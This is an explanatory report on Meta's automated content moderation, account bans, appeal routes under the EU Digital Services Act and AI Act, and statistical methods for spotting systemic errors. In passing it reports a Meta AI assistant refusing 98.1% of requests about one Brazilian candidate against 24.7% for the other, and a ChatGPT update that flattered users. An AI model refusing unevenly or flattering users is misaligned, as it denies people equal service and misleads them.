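Meta said in March that it would introduce more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It would use each system only once it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. The Financial Times reported that three months later, about half of the review requests that used to go to people were going to large language models, and that Meta wanted to automate at least 90% in some categories of violation before the end of the year (cited in Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*). The models also review posts and advertisements, so AI did not necessarily decide half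 of all bans or appeals.

The Financial Times's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. The change also seems to have removed some of the staff who would notice a fault. Employees told the Guardian in November that moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one employee had several times gone to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone. These employees are anonymous and had just watched colleagues lose their jobs, so their account may be one-sided. If it is accurate, a complaint could now reach a Meta employee who recognises the problem but has nobody to pass it to.

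### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

In its fullest statement on accuracy, Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems on average "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

Meta did not say who judged which decisions were mistakes. One method would be to count successful appeals. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people, 400 of them appeal, and half of those win. Meta then records 200 mistakes. If appeals become harder to win and only 43.5% succeed, it records 174, or 13% fewer, although it has wrongly banned just as many people. This method would also count Hanson's ban as correct because her appeal failed.

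The word "tests" suggests a better method, in which reviewers label a sample of decisions as right or wrong whether or not anyone appealed. But the result depends on what the reviewers can see. Constantin reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and that she then lost the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, a reviewer who looked only at the post would agree that it broke the rules, and the test would count the decision as correct even though it wrongly punished Rodney. Meta's figure is also about enforcement against content, so it may not hold for bans, where a mistake harms the user far more than losing one post.

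The average error rate can fall even as it rises for some users. Meta's employees said that the models struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Suppose that human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, while a model gets 8% wrong in English, which accounts for 90% of decisions, and 15% wrong in other languages. The model's average error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the humans', but speakers of other languages face 50% more mistakes than before. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can adapt to local slang. That would address the employees' concern only if the models were also accurate in those languages.

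The gains probably vary a lot. Meta says that in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the new AI caught twice as much violating content as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The 13% average comes from different tests, but an average so far below 60% suggests that some other categories improved little or got worse.

A lower error rate can also go with more errors. With invented figures:

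| | Human reviewers | AI, same workload | AI, double the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Mistakes | 100,000 | 87,000 | 174,000 |

The total number of mistakes rises once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15%. Bot Mutiny reports that one employee worried that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale. Meta gave percentages without totals, so we can't tell from them whether total mistakes have risen. But some of the extra decisions will stop real scams, and finding 10% more violations benefits the people those posts would have harmed.

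The 10% increase in violations found makes the 13% reduction in mistakes harder to interpret, because Meta could mean either the number of wrongful removals or their share of all removals. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, and the AI finds 990 real violations instead of 900. If the number of wrongful removals falls by 13%, the AI wrongly removes 87 posts, but if their share falls by 13%, it wrongly removes about 94, only 6% fewer than the human reviewers.

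Meta has a fair reply to some of its critics. People make mistakes too, and Meta told the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. Those cases are therefore weak evidence about the new models, which might have prevented some of them. Meta describes AI that recognised a takeover from a login in a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, none of which would look alarming alone. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year. However, Constantin notes that in May 2026 hackers used Meta's own AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

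### Asking the same system twice

A model that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still be bad at reviewing its own decisions. If a model wrongly banned 1,000 people, a separate reviewer who is right nine times in ten would restore 900 of their accounts. The same model, given the same posts and instructions, might restore none, because these are the cases it gets wrong. The Oversight Board made this objection to appeals that repeat the same automated process.

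New information could change the outcome of an appeal, even if AI reviews it. Rodney could have explained that hackers had taken over her accounts, and an AI review that checked her login history might have reversed the ban. The Board therefore wants users to be able to give written reasons, and companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases. It considers this most important for "one and done" bans, where a user can lose the whole account through one wrong decision.

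### The Oversight Board's pilot case

The Board published this advice on 4 June 2026, in its first decision about a whole account. Its rules do not allow it to hear ordinary users' appeals against account bans, so it could take this case only because Meta referred it. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, whose owner had twice posted a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board upheld the ban.

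Meta thus chose a case in which the ban was easy to defend, so the decision could not test whether Meta bans innocent people. The Board heard about that question from the public instead, in more than 750 comments that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it. Others had lost their accounts after strangers broke into them.

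These commenters chose to write in, so their complaints, like the Medicare appeals, cannot be used to calculate an error rate. But if many people report the same false accusation, Meta could look for a shared cause, such as a faulty classifier, without knowing how common the error is.

The Board's principles for Meta and other platforms say that companies should publish their rules and the number of strikes that leads to a ban. They should tell a banned user which rule she broke and what part automation played, and she should still be able to see this after losing the account. They should also publish how many accounts they disable under each rule, by region and language. The Board found that Meta's explanations contradicted each other, since one page put a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten.

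The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so Meta has none to accept or reject. The Board expects to make some in future account cases. *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, by Board member McConnell, credits Meta with working on some of these problems and mentions the AI support assistant it launched this year. The assistant is supposed to make it easier to see why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. Meta reports that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were positive, but that group probably includes many who wanted to reset a password and few whom Meta had permanently banned.

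### Who gets to speak to a person

The journalist in the pilot case got help because she knew people who worked at Meta, and even they had to raise her complaint twice. After the first attempt, Meta removed a post that insulted her and gave the account a strike. It found the two threats and banned the account only after the second attempt. The Oversight Board wrote that anyone without such contacts would have had "no recourse". SMEX, a digital rights group, considers this a form of discrimination. The Board also considered the delay unfair to the man who made the threats, because earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change his behaviour.

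Rodney had no such contacts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Ann Austin, who founded PRAZZLE Arts, a platform for artists in Hamburg, bought Meta Verified subscriptions on Facebook and Instagram because Meta promises subscribers access to human support staff. Ströbele Romero reports that Austin reached a person once, and that person could not help. After a few months, Meta permanently disabled the account. Some people who commented to the Board said that they had opened a new account just to buy the subscription, and that Meta then disabled it because banned users may not open another.

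Meta quickly restored two prominent political accounts in October 2026, whereas Hanson waited a week for a refusal. It suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, in the middle of a national day of action. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was back after about 90 minutes, though the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., and that a Meta spokesman publicly called the suspension an error that evening. Ten days later, Meta suspended a campaign page belonging to Angie Nixon, a candidate for the US Senate. The notice gave her about 180 days to appeal, but she complained on X instead, and the page was back by the next morning, according to *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026). Even hours offline can matter a great deal to a campaign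 a week before a vote.

In Brazil, Meta promised human review of some account restrictions only after a court order. President Lula's campaign had accused Meta of restricting its posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, which Meta denied. On 15 October the country's electoral court, the TSE, ordered Meta to treat the two equally. Meta then told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*), but it did not extend this promise to ordinary Brazilian users.

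In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, the judge in charge of the case found that Meta had only partly carried out the order for human review. Richter (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* that on 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million). The fine was for late, incomplete and opaque compliance. The judge could not establish in such a fast procedure whether Meta had meant to favour a candidate.

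The court did obtain data from Meta that no individual appeal could have produced. The data showed that Meta's AI assistant had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other before Meta corrected it. A voter whose question the assistant refused could not have known that it usually answered the same question about the other candidate.

### What the company learns from unequal access

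When some people can reach Meta's staff and most cannot, the company gets a distorted picture of its mistakes. Suppose that in a hypothetical month it wrongly bans 10,000 people, of whom 100 are famous or know an employee. Eighty of those 100 reach someone who recognises the mistake, but only 99 of the other 9,900 do. Meta then knows of 179 mistakes, and nearly half of them affected a group that received 1% of the wrongful bans.

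The two groups may also suffer different kinds of mistakes. Meta's spokesman first blamed the No Kings suspension on unusually frequent posting. The next day, according to Wallace, he said that security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles and posts. Engineers who study such cases will learn how their systems treat very busy accounts at election time, but much less about false fraud accusations against small business owners.

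Special access can also reduce the pressure to improve the ordinary process, just as roads reduced the pressure to improve the railways in Hirschman's Nigerian example. A politician who can get her page back overnight has less reason to campaign for better appeals for everyone else. Restoring accounts one at a time can leave the underlying fault in place, as happened when the Australian government cancelled individual Robodebt debts. Meta could avoid this by using each prominent case to search for other accounts that the same trigger caught.

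Some priority is reasonable, since a journalist facing death threats should not wait behind someone disputing a copyright strike. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, recommend a priority route for activists and journalists, but also want a person to review every permanent ban of an established account run by a human. Limiting review to established accounts matters because McConnell puts the number of accounts Meta disables at billions a year, and one person with a script can create hundreds per second. People could not review all of those. But if one in 10,000 of a billion disabled accounts belonged to a genuine user who had done nothing wrong, 100,000 people would need a review. Skeadas and colleagues also want platforms to publish their AI's errors and how often they reverse decisions.

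Knowing someone at Meta may already help less than it used to. According to Harrison Dupré, a Meta employee told the Guardian that even people with contacts at the company now find it very difficult to reach anyone who can help. This makes access slightly more equal, but only because Meta now hears less from the people who used to get through.

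## European rights to complain about automated decisions

In theory, a user in the European Union can challenge a ban by Meta without knowing anyone at the company. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires platforms to explain such decisions, reconsider them on request and cooperate with outside bodies that review them. It has applied in full since February 2024, so there is now some evidence of whether a legal right to complain restores the feedback channel. Platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions after users appealed. But when people whose accounts were closed by a platform turn to an outside body, the platform hardly ever sends the material the body needs to examine the case.

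### One complaint in three stages

Suppose that Ana, a baker in Porto, runs a prize draw on Instagram. On 1 March, Meta's software mistakes the draw for a scam and disables her account. (Ana is invented.)

Under Article 17, Meta must send Ana a clear and specific statement of reasons. It must cover the facts behind the ban, the rule she supposedly broke, why her post broke it, and how she can challenge the decision. Just citing "fraud" would not be enough. Meta must also disclose whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. Once Ana knows that the prize draw caused the ban, she can explain it when she challenges the decision.

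Article 20 gives Ana at least six months to complain to Meta, free of charge. If her complaint contains sufficient grounds, such as a photograph of the winner holding the cake, Meta must restore the account without undue delay. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and a platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Meta therefore can't let a model reject Ana's complaint on its own. It is less clear how much the human has to do. A reviewer who confirms a model's refusals every few seconds arguably supervises them, but is unlikely to notice evidence like Ana's photograph.

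If Meta refuses after a week, Ana can take the dispute under Article 21 to any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The body must be independent, and its members' pay cannot depend on who wins. Users pay little or nothing, and platforms cover the costs. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) counts nine such bodies in eight countries.

Ana chooses Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which handles disputes about Instagram and five other platforms. It has no form in Portuguese, so she fills in the Spanish one. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the next steps. The Centre asks Meta for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, and its reviewers decide whether the ban followed Meta's policies. If Meta sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can rule for Ana by default. Decisions take 65 days on average, so she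 might win in mid-May.

Meta must engage with the Centre in good faith but does not have to follow the Centre's ruling, so Ana could win and still have no account. She can also go to court, though a lawsuit may well cost her more than the account earns.

When platforms reject a complaint, they must tell the person that these outside bodies exist. Camille Hanson ran her teaching business from Portugal, so she probably had the right to take her complaint to one of them, but she was told that she could not request another review, with no mention of this right.

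### How real complaints have fared

Most corrections come through platforms' own complaint systems. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through these systems, and platforms had reversed 30% of them. The Commission credits the DSA, but Facebook and other large platforms accepted some appeals before the law, so some of these reversals would have happened without it.

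Users take far fewer disputes to outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 between April 2025 and March 2026, so users file thousands of internal appeals for every dispute they take to the Centre. Few users seem to know about the option, and the Centre complains that platforms have made no progress in telling them. Even so, the Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had begun to accept new kinds of cases.

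About 12,400 of the 24,000 disputes were eligible, and Appeals Centre Europe made some 10,300 decisions. In 72% of them, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content. In the rest, it examined the content and disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Combining the two kinds of ruling would give an overturn rate of 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the content. The Centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025) could mislead readers in this way, because it counted default rulings when it reported that more than three quarters of decisions had overturned the platform.

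The 59% is also an average of very different disputes:

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of these that overturned the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| To get a post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| To have somebody else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

About three quarters of the decisions on content concerned other people's posts. Three campaigning organisations submitted the disputes behind more than a third of all decisions on content, and they presumably chose posts they expected to win on. The 35% figure is the relevant one for someone like Ana, but it is based on the few cases in which a platform sent its evidence. If platforms tend to send evidence when it supports the ban, the true share of unjustified bans among these disputes is higher.

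Meta sent the Centre content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, or about 2%. The Centre overturned 31 of these bans after seeing the evidence, according to its figures. In the other eligible disputes, users could at best get a default ruling, from which Meta can't learn whether the ban was right.

Platforms sometimes tell the Centre that they cannot find the content, and Eder and colleagues report that some platforms do struggle to trace a moderation decision through their own systems. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent nothing at first, saying it could not share user data until the Centre had the necessary privacy safeguards. The two removed this practical obstacle within months by signing a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content.

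The Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, and the Hungarian body has also rejected cases where hacking led to a suspension. Many of the people who wrote to Meta's Oversight Board had these problems. Hackers seized Athenia Rodney's accounts, and Meta then closed them over alleged child exploitation material. A European in her position would have trouble finding a body to hear the complaint.

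### Whether platforms comply

Appeals Centre Europe gets no consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions. User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, routinely asks for this information. Eder and colleagues report that cases ended in line with its conclusions about 90% of the time at TikTok and 13% at Meta. Those rates include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and there was nothing to carry out. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

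Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so all of them would benefit if platforms used the system more. That conflict of interest does not explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, since the same body measured both. Meta's cases may have included more closed accounts, which could explain some of the gap. But the law is the same for both companies, so a ruling's effect evidently depends heavily on which company receives it.

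Meta has a partial defence here too. When User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it lacked the necessary information in 66% of its decisions, and it nearly always ruled for the user in those cases. A platform might reasonably hesitate to restore a post that no outside reviewer has seen, but it could have avoided this problem by sending the post. Under the present rules, a platform can send nothing, lose the case, pay the fee and then ignore the result.

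User Rights also forwards each complainant's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to reconsider. This settled 35.8% of completed cases without a ruling, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Platforms could presumably have corrected many of these mistakes at the Article 20 stage if someone there had read the explanation then.

### The Commission's case against Meta

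Until now, Facebook and Instagram users could not give Meta an explanation when they appealed. On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its provisional view that Meta did not let people challenge moderation decisions effectively, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the Commission objected that users could neither say why they were appealing nor provide evidence.

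The Commission also objected to Meta's process for reporting other users' illegal posts. A report took 11 to 20 clicks, and prompts urged people to consult a lawyer first. Meta denied that it had broken the law.

The case ended without a decision on that question. On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted promises from Meta and made them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months, until about the end of March 2027, to add a text box to its appeals, let users attach up to three files, and let people reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, notes that the company escaped a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission can still impose a fine on that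 scale if Meta breaks its promises.

This is the best evidence so far that European complaints can change a system and not just a single decision. Commission officials said they had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, according to Heise's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*, and the new form will be available to every user in the EU, including those who never complained. But the Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so users will have waited almost three years for it. The form also doesn't determine how carefully anyone reads what Ana writes, or make Meta send her post to the Appeals Centre.

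### Ana's account and the other 399

Critics object that the DSA's complaint rights can repair single decisions but don't oblige anyone to correct the system. Suppose the software that banned Ana has also closed 399 other accounts over honest prize draws. If she wins her complaint, Meta may restore her account, but Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't require it to look for the others or adjust the software. These articles would not have stopped Robodebt, where the department cancelled disputed debts one at a time.

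In March 2026, a group called Vigilia Tech sent Appeals Centre Europe hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram, posted during or after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. The Centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed by the time of its report, and several of the comments were still online. This suggests a common fault, but the Centre rules on each dispute separately and makes no general observations about policy in its decisions.

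The reviewers also accept most of the rules as they are. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than to act on reports of illegal content. The Centre considers human rights when it interprets those terms, but it mainly checks whether the platform followed them. A user who thinks a rule is unfair has much the same problem as the Dutch parents in whose cases judges checked that the benefits office had applied the all-or-nothing rule correctly.

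There are decent reasons to limit these bodies' powers. They see few cases, and those cases are far from a random sample. Nine bodies could also give a platform nine different instructions. It makes more sense for a regulator to order changes to the system, and other parts of the DSA provide for this.

Every year, platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess the risks their systems create, including their moderation systems (Article 34). They must then take reasonable measures against those risks, which can include carrying out the decisions of out-of-court dispute bodies (Article 35). They must also pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of disputes that went to these bodies, the outcomes and the share of decisions the platform implemented. If a platform's figures differ from those of the bodies, a regulator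 has a reason to investigate.

Platforms also send their statements of reasons to a public database, described in the European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*. A researcher could use the database to look for a sudden rise in fraud bans, but not to find out how many of the banned users were honest.

Campaigning organisations have started to supply some of the missing comparison. digiQ, a Slovak group, sent the Centre posts that attacked Roma, migrants and other minorities. Most were in Slovak, and they had either escaped the platforms' automated filters or gone unassessed. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases where it saw the content. digiQ chose the posts, so this is not a general error rate, but it suggests where platforms should look for mistakes. The Centre passed these cases, along with those of a Polish and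 a Belgian group, to the EU regulators who write a report on systemic risks. It made more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes, but knew of only a handful that a platform had carried out.

The yearly risk assessments have not guaranteed correction either. On 3 December 2026, three days after settling the case about complaints, the Commission published preliminary findings on scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments, Meta failed to learn from experience, and users who recognised the scams lacked adequate tools to report them. Meta can still contest this. If the Commission is right, a company can describe the same problem four years in a row without solving it. But the Commission can now use those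 four assessments as part of its evidence against Meta, and a fine would give the company the incentive that Ana's default ruling does not.

### Complaint, explanation and monitoring under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, people can complain about AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans or welfare. A complaint can lead an authority to act on the system, but it does not give the complainant a right to a new decision in her own case.

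Under Article 85 of the *EU AI Act*, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The authority must take complaints into account in its monitoring. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used in hiring, credit scoring or public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

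Article 72 requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use, whether or not anyone complains. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The article does not require suppliers to ask the people affected, so a supplier might not learn of problems that its customers don't report.

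Most of this is not yet in effect. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final version became law in July 2026, a few days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the new dates. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out, and Article 85 falls under it. Articles 72 and 86 have no postponed date of their own, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect until the rules for those systems apply:

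| Provision | Probable date of practical effect |
|---|---|
| Article 85, complaint to an authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86, explanation of a decision | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72, monitoring of systems for uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72, monitoring of AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, the date Cooley gives for high-risk systems intended for their use. In the original Act, that date covered systems already on the market. The amendments also give medium-sized companies more flexibility in how they monitor their systems. Until the new rights take effect, people can use data protection law to contest some fully automated decisions.

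The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful test of Article 86, since the Act treats systems that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits as high-risk. An explanation of the main elements of the decision might have told a parent that €500 was missing, which the office often failed to tell parents. But the office could have argued that its risk model only selected the parent's file and that an official then decided from the documents, in which case the article might not apply. Even a full explanation would have left the all-or-nothing rule in force. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules people have defined.

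## Pooled reports and random checks: evidence that does not depend on appeals

Europe's complaint rights depend on one person disputing one decision, so they provide little evidence about people who never complain or about faults that show up only across many cases. An organisation can also look for such faults by pooling people's reports about a system and searching them for patterns, or by checking randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone objected.

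### How pooled reporting works

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for pooling reports, first published in 2025. Each reporting scheme covers a single system, such as one bank's loan algorithm. Anyone the system affects can report a bad experience, including people who never use it, such as the family of a ChatGPT user. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and acts if they show a worrying pattern.

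What happens to the results depends heavily on who collects them. An operator that collects reports about its own system can fix problems at once, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. A hospital that buys an AI product can't rewrite it, but can push the supplier for changes and change how its own staff use the product. A charity or regulator knows less about the system and has no control over it, though it can go to the press or to court.

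An ordinary complaints office may never combine its reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling trends in the bureau's database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings. US health agencies, by contrast, search VAERS, their database of suspected vaccine side effects, for problems that people report unusually often, and have discovered real side effects this way.

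Social media sometimes pools reports by accident. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, likes and reposts on Twitter showed that many people had the same complaint, and OpenAI withdrew the update. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT. These posts read as separate personal stories and did not lead to a quick response, though the problem was also harder to fix because OpenAI could not simply restore an older version. A fault that affects few people, or doesn't make a funny post, is unlikely to spread on social media at all.

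### A running test for groups that report too often

Pooled reports can show whether a system harms some groups more than others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, devised a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system deals with. Suppose women over 65 make up 10% of a bank's loan applicants. If the administrator chooses a factor, β, of 1.5, the test checks whether these women send more than 15% of the reports.

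Reports arrive one at a time, and somebody who runs an ordinary significance test after each one will get far too many false alarms. The version of the test that worked best overall avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group:

new total = old total × (1 + λ × (x − β × group's share of applicants))

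Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies her money by 1.425, and any other report multiplies it by 0.925. If the group sends 15% of the reports, the bets are fair, because 0.15 × 1.425 + 0.85 × 0.925 = 1. The chance that fair bets will ever turn $1 into $200 is at most one in 200.

If the administrator tests 20 groups, each with its own gambler, and flags any group whose gambler reaches $200, the chance of even one false alarm is at most 20 in 200, or 10%. This holds however long the test runs. If the group in fact sends 30% of the reports, its gambler typically gets there after about 103 reports. Had the administrator tested that group alone, $10 would have been enough, which takes about 45 reports. Watching 20 groups instead of one therefore only slightly more than doubles the wait.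 (In the real method, the size of the bet adjusts as reports come in.)

### What the test assumes about who reports

A flag means that a group sends more than its share of reports, which may or may not mean that it suffers more harm. To draw that conclusion, the administrator has to assume a limit, b, on how much more readily the group reports than the average person does:

group's risk of harm ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

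If the test flags a group at a β of 1.75, and no group reports more than 25% more readily than average, the group's risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

That assumption can easily fail. In this report's opening example, a benefits system made as many errors about office workers as about casual workers, but office workers reported 40% of theirs and casual workers 4%. If the two groups are the same size, office workers send 91% of the reports. A test at a β of 1.5 would flag office workers, although the system treats them no worse than anyone else, and would never flag casual workers. The true value of b is about 1.8 here, but the administrator can't learn this from the reports.

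The administrator also needs to know each group's share of the people the system deals with. An operator usually has this information, but an outsider may have to estimate it.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and fed in the reports in the order they arrived. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Studies confirming that young men were most at risk came out later. The comparison slightly favors the test, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. In 2021 someone would first have had to suspect it, perhaps from the case studies doctors were publishing.

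The second trial used real mortgage refusals from 2019 at three large US lenders, but the researchers had to simulate who would report them. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and divided people into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The table gives average results for the betting test when financially sound applicants were the most likely to report:

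| β | Reports before the first flag | Flagged group's true risk compared with average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 times |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 times |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 times |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 times |

A stricter test finds a more severely harmed group, but it needs many more reports. When the researchers assumed instead that applicants with the worst finances reported most, the test flagged its first group sooner, but that group was usually less badly harmed. A faster version of the test did poorly under that assumption. At a β of 1.6, the groups it flagged had an average risk only 1.05 times the norm. An administrator would do best to start with a low β and raise it as reports accumulate, which the betting test allows.

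### Cost, false reports and use so far

People can also manipulate the test by sending false reports. Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants and sends 100 of 1,000 genuine reports. Adding 59 fake ones would raise its share of reports above 15%. The administrator could check some reports against the operator's records, but an outside administrator may not have access to them. An operator that doesn't want to learn about problems can also make the reporting form hard to find.

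Outside schemes also struggle to pay for themselves. UberCheats, a browser extension that helped gig workers check their pay, no longer exists. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, has done better, helping them organise and contributing to new legislation. But as of June 2026, the reporting plan identified no public scheme for AI systems that met its full definition and was in mainstream use.

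Hospitals have come close to this with AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) analysed comments that doctors at a large US hospital system had typed into one such program. They removed comments unrelated to safety and grouped the rest by computer. The largest group, 18.5% of the comments, was about medication errors such as wrong doses.

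The doctors commented on only 467 of 50,123 consultations. Of the 470 doctors, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 comments. A cluster of complaints about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine. The lack of comments from other doctors doesn't show that their notes were accurate either, since a doctor can correct a note without reporting the mistake. The researchers analysed the comments afterwards, and their long-term goal is a system that raises alarms as comments arrive.

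Pooling reports mainly repairs the fourth step of the feedback channel, where the operator sees the pattern. People still have to notice and report errors, and someone still has to check whether the reports are right.

### Checking decisions at random

Random review needs no reports at all. Reviewers draw, say, 400 cases from the decisions that nobody appealed, read each file and judge whether the decision was right. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

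margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of wrong decisions and n is the number of cases reviewed. The margin is widest when half the decisions are wrong. With 400 cases, that maximum is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. If the reviewers find 80 wrong decisions among the 400, the estimate is 20%, give or take 3.9 points.

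The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 400 cases is as informative about four million decisions as about 40,000. If the total is small, the margin of error is narrower. With that result, one sample of unappealed Medicare Advantage refusals would narrow the possible share of wrong denials from between 9.3% and 98% to a range about seven percentage points wide.

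At an hour per file, one reviewer could check 400 cases in ten working weeks, which is little work for a system that makes millions of decisions. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many cases. A small group with 10% of the decisions contributes only about 40 cases to the sample, so the margin for that group can be as wide as 15 points.

The margin of error covers only sampling error, not the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and the reviewers misjudge one case in ten. They will catch 90% of the wrong decisions but also mark 10% of the right ones as wrong, and will report an error rate of about 14%. So the reviewers must be competent. They must also be independent of the operator and have the full file, including any sign that a banned account was hacked.

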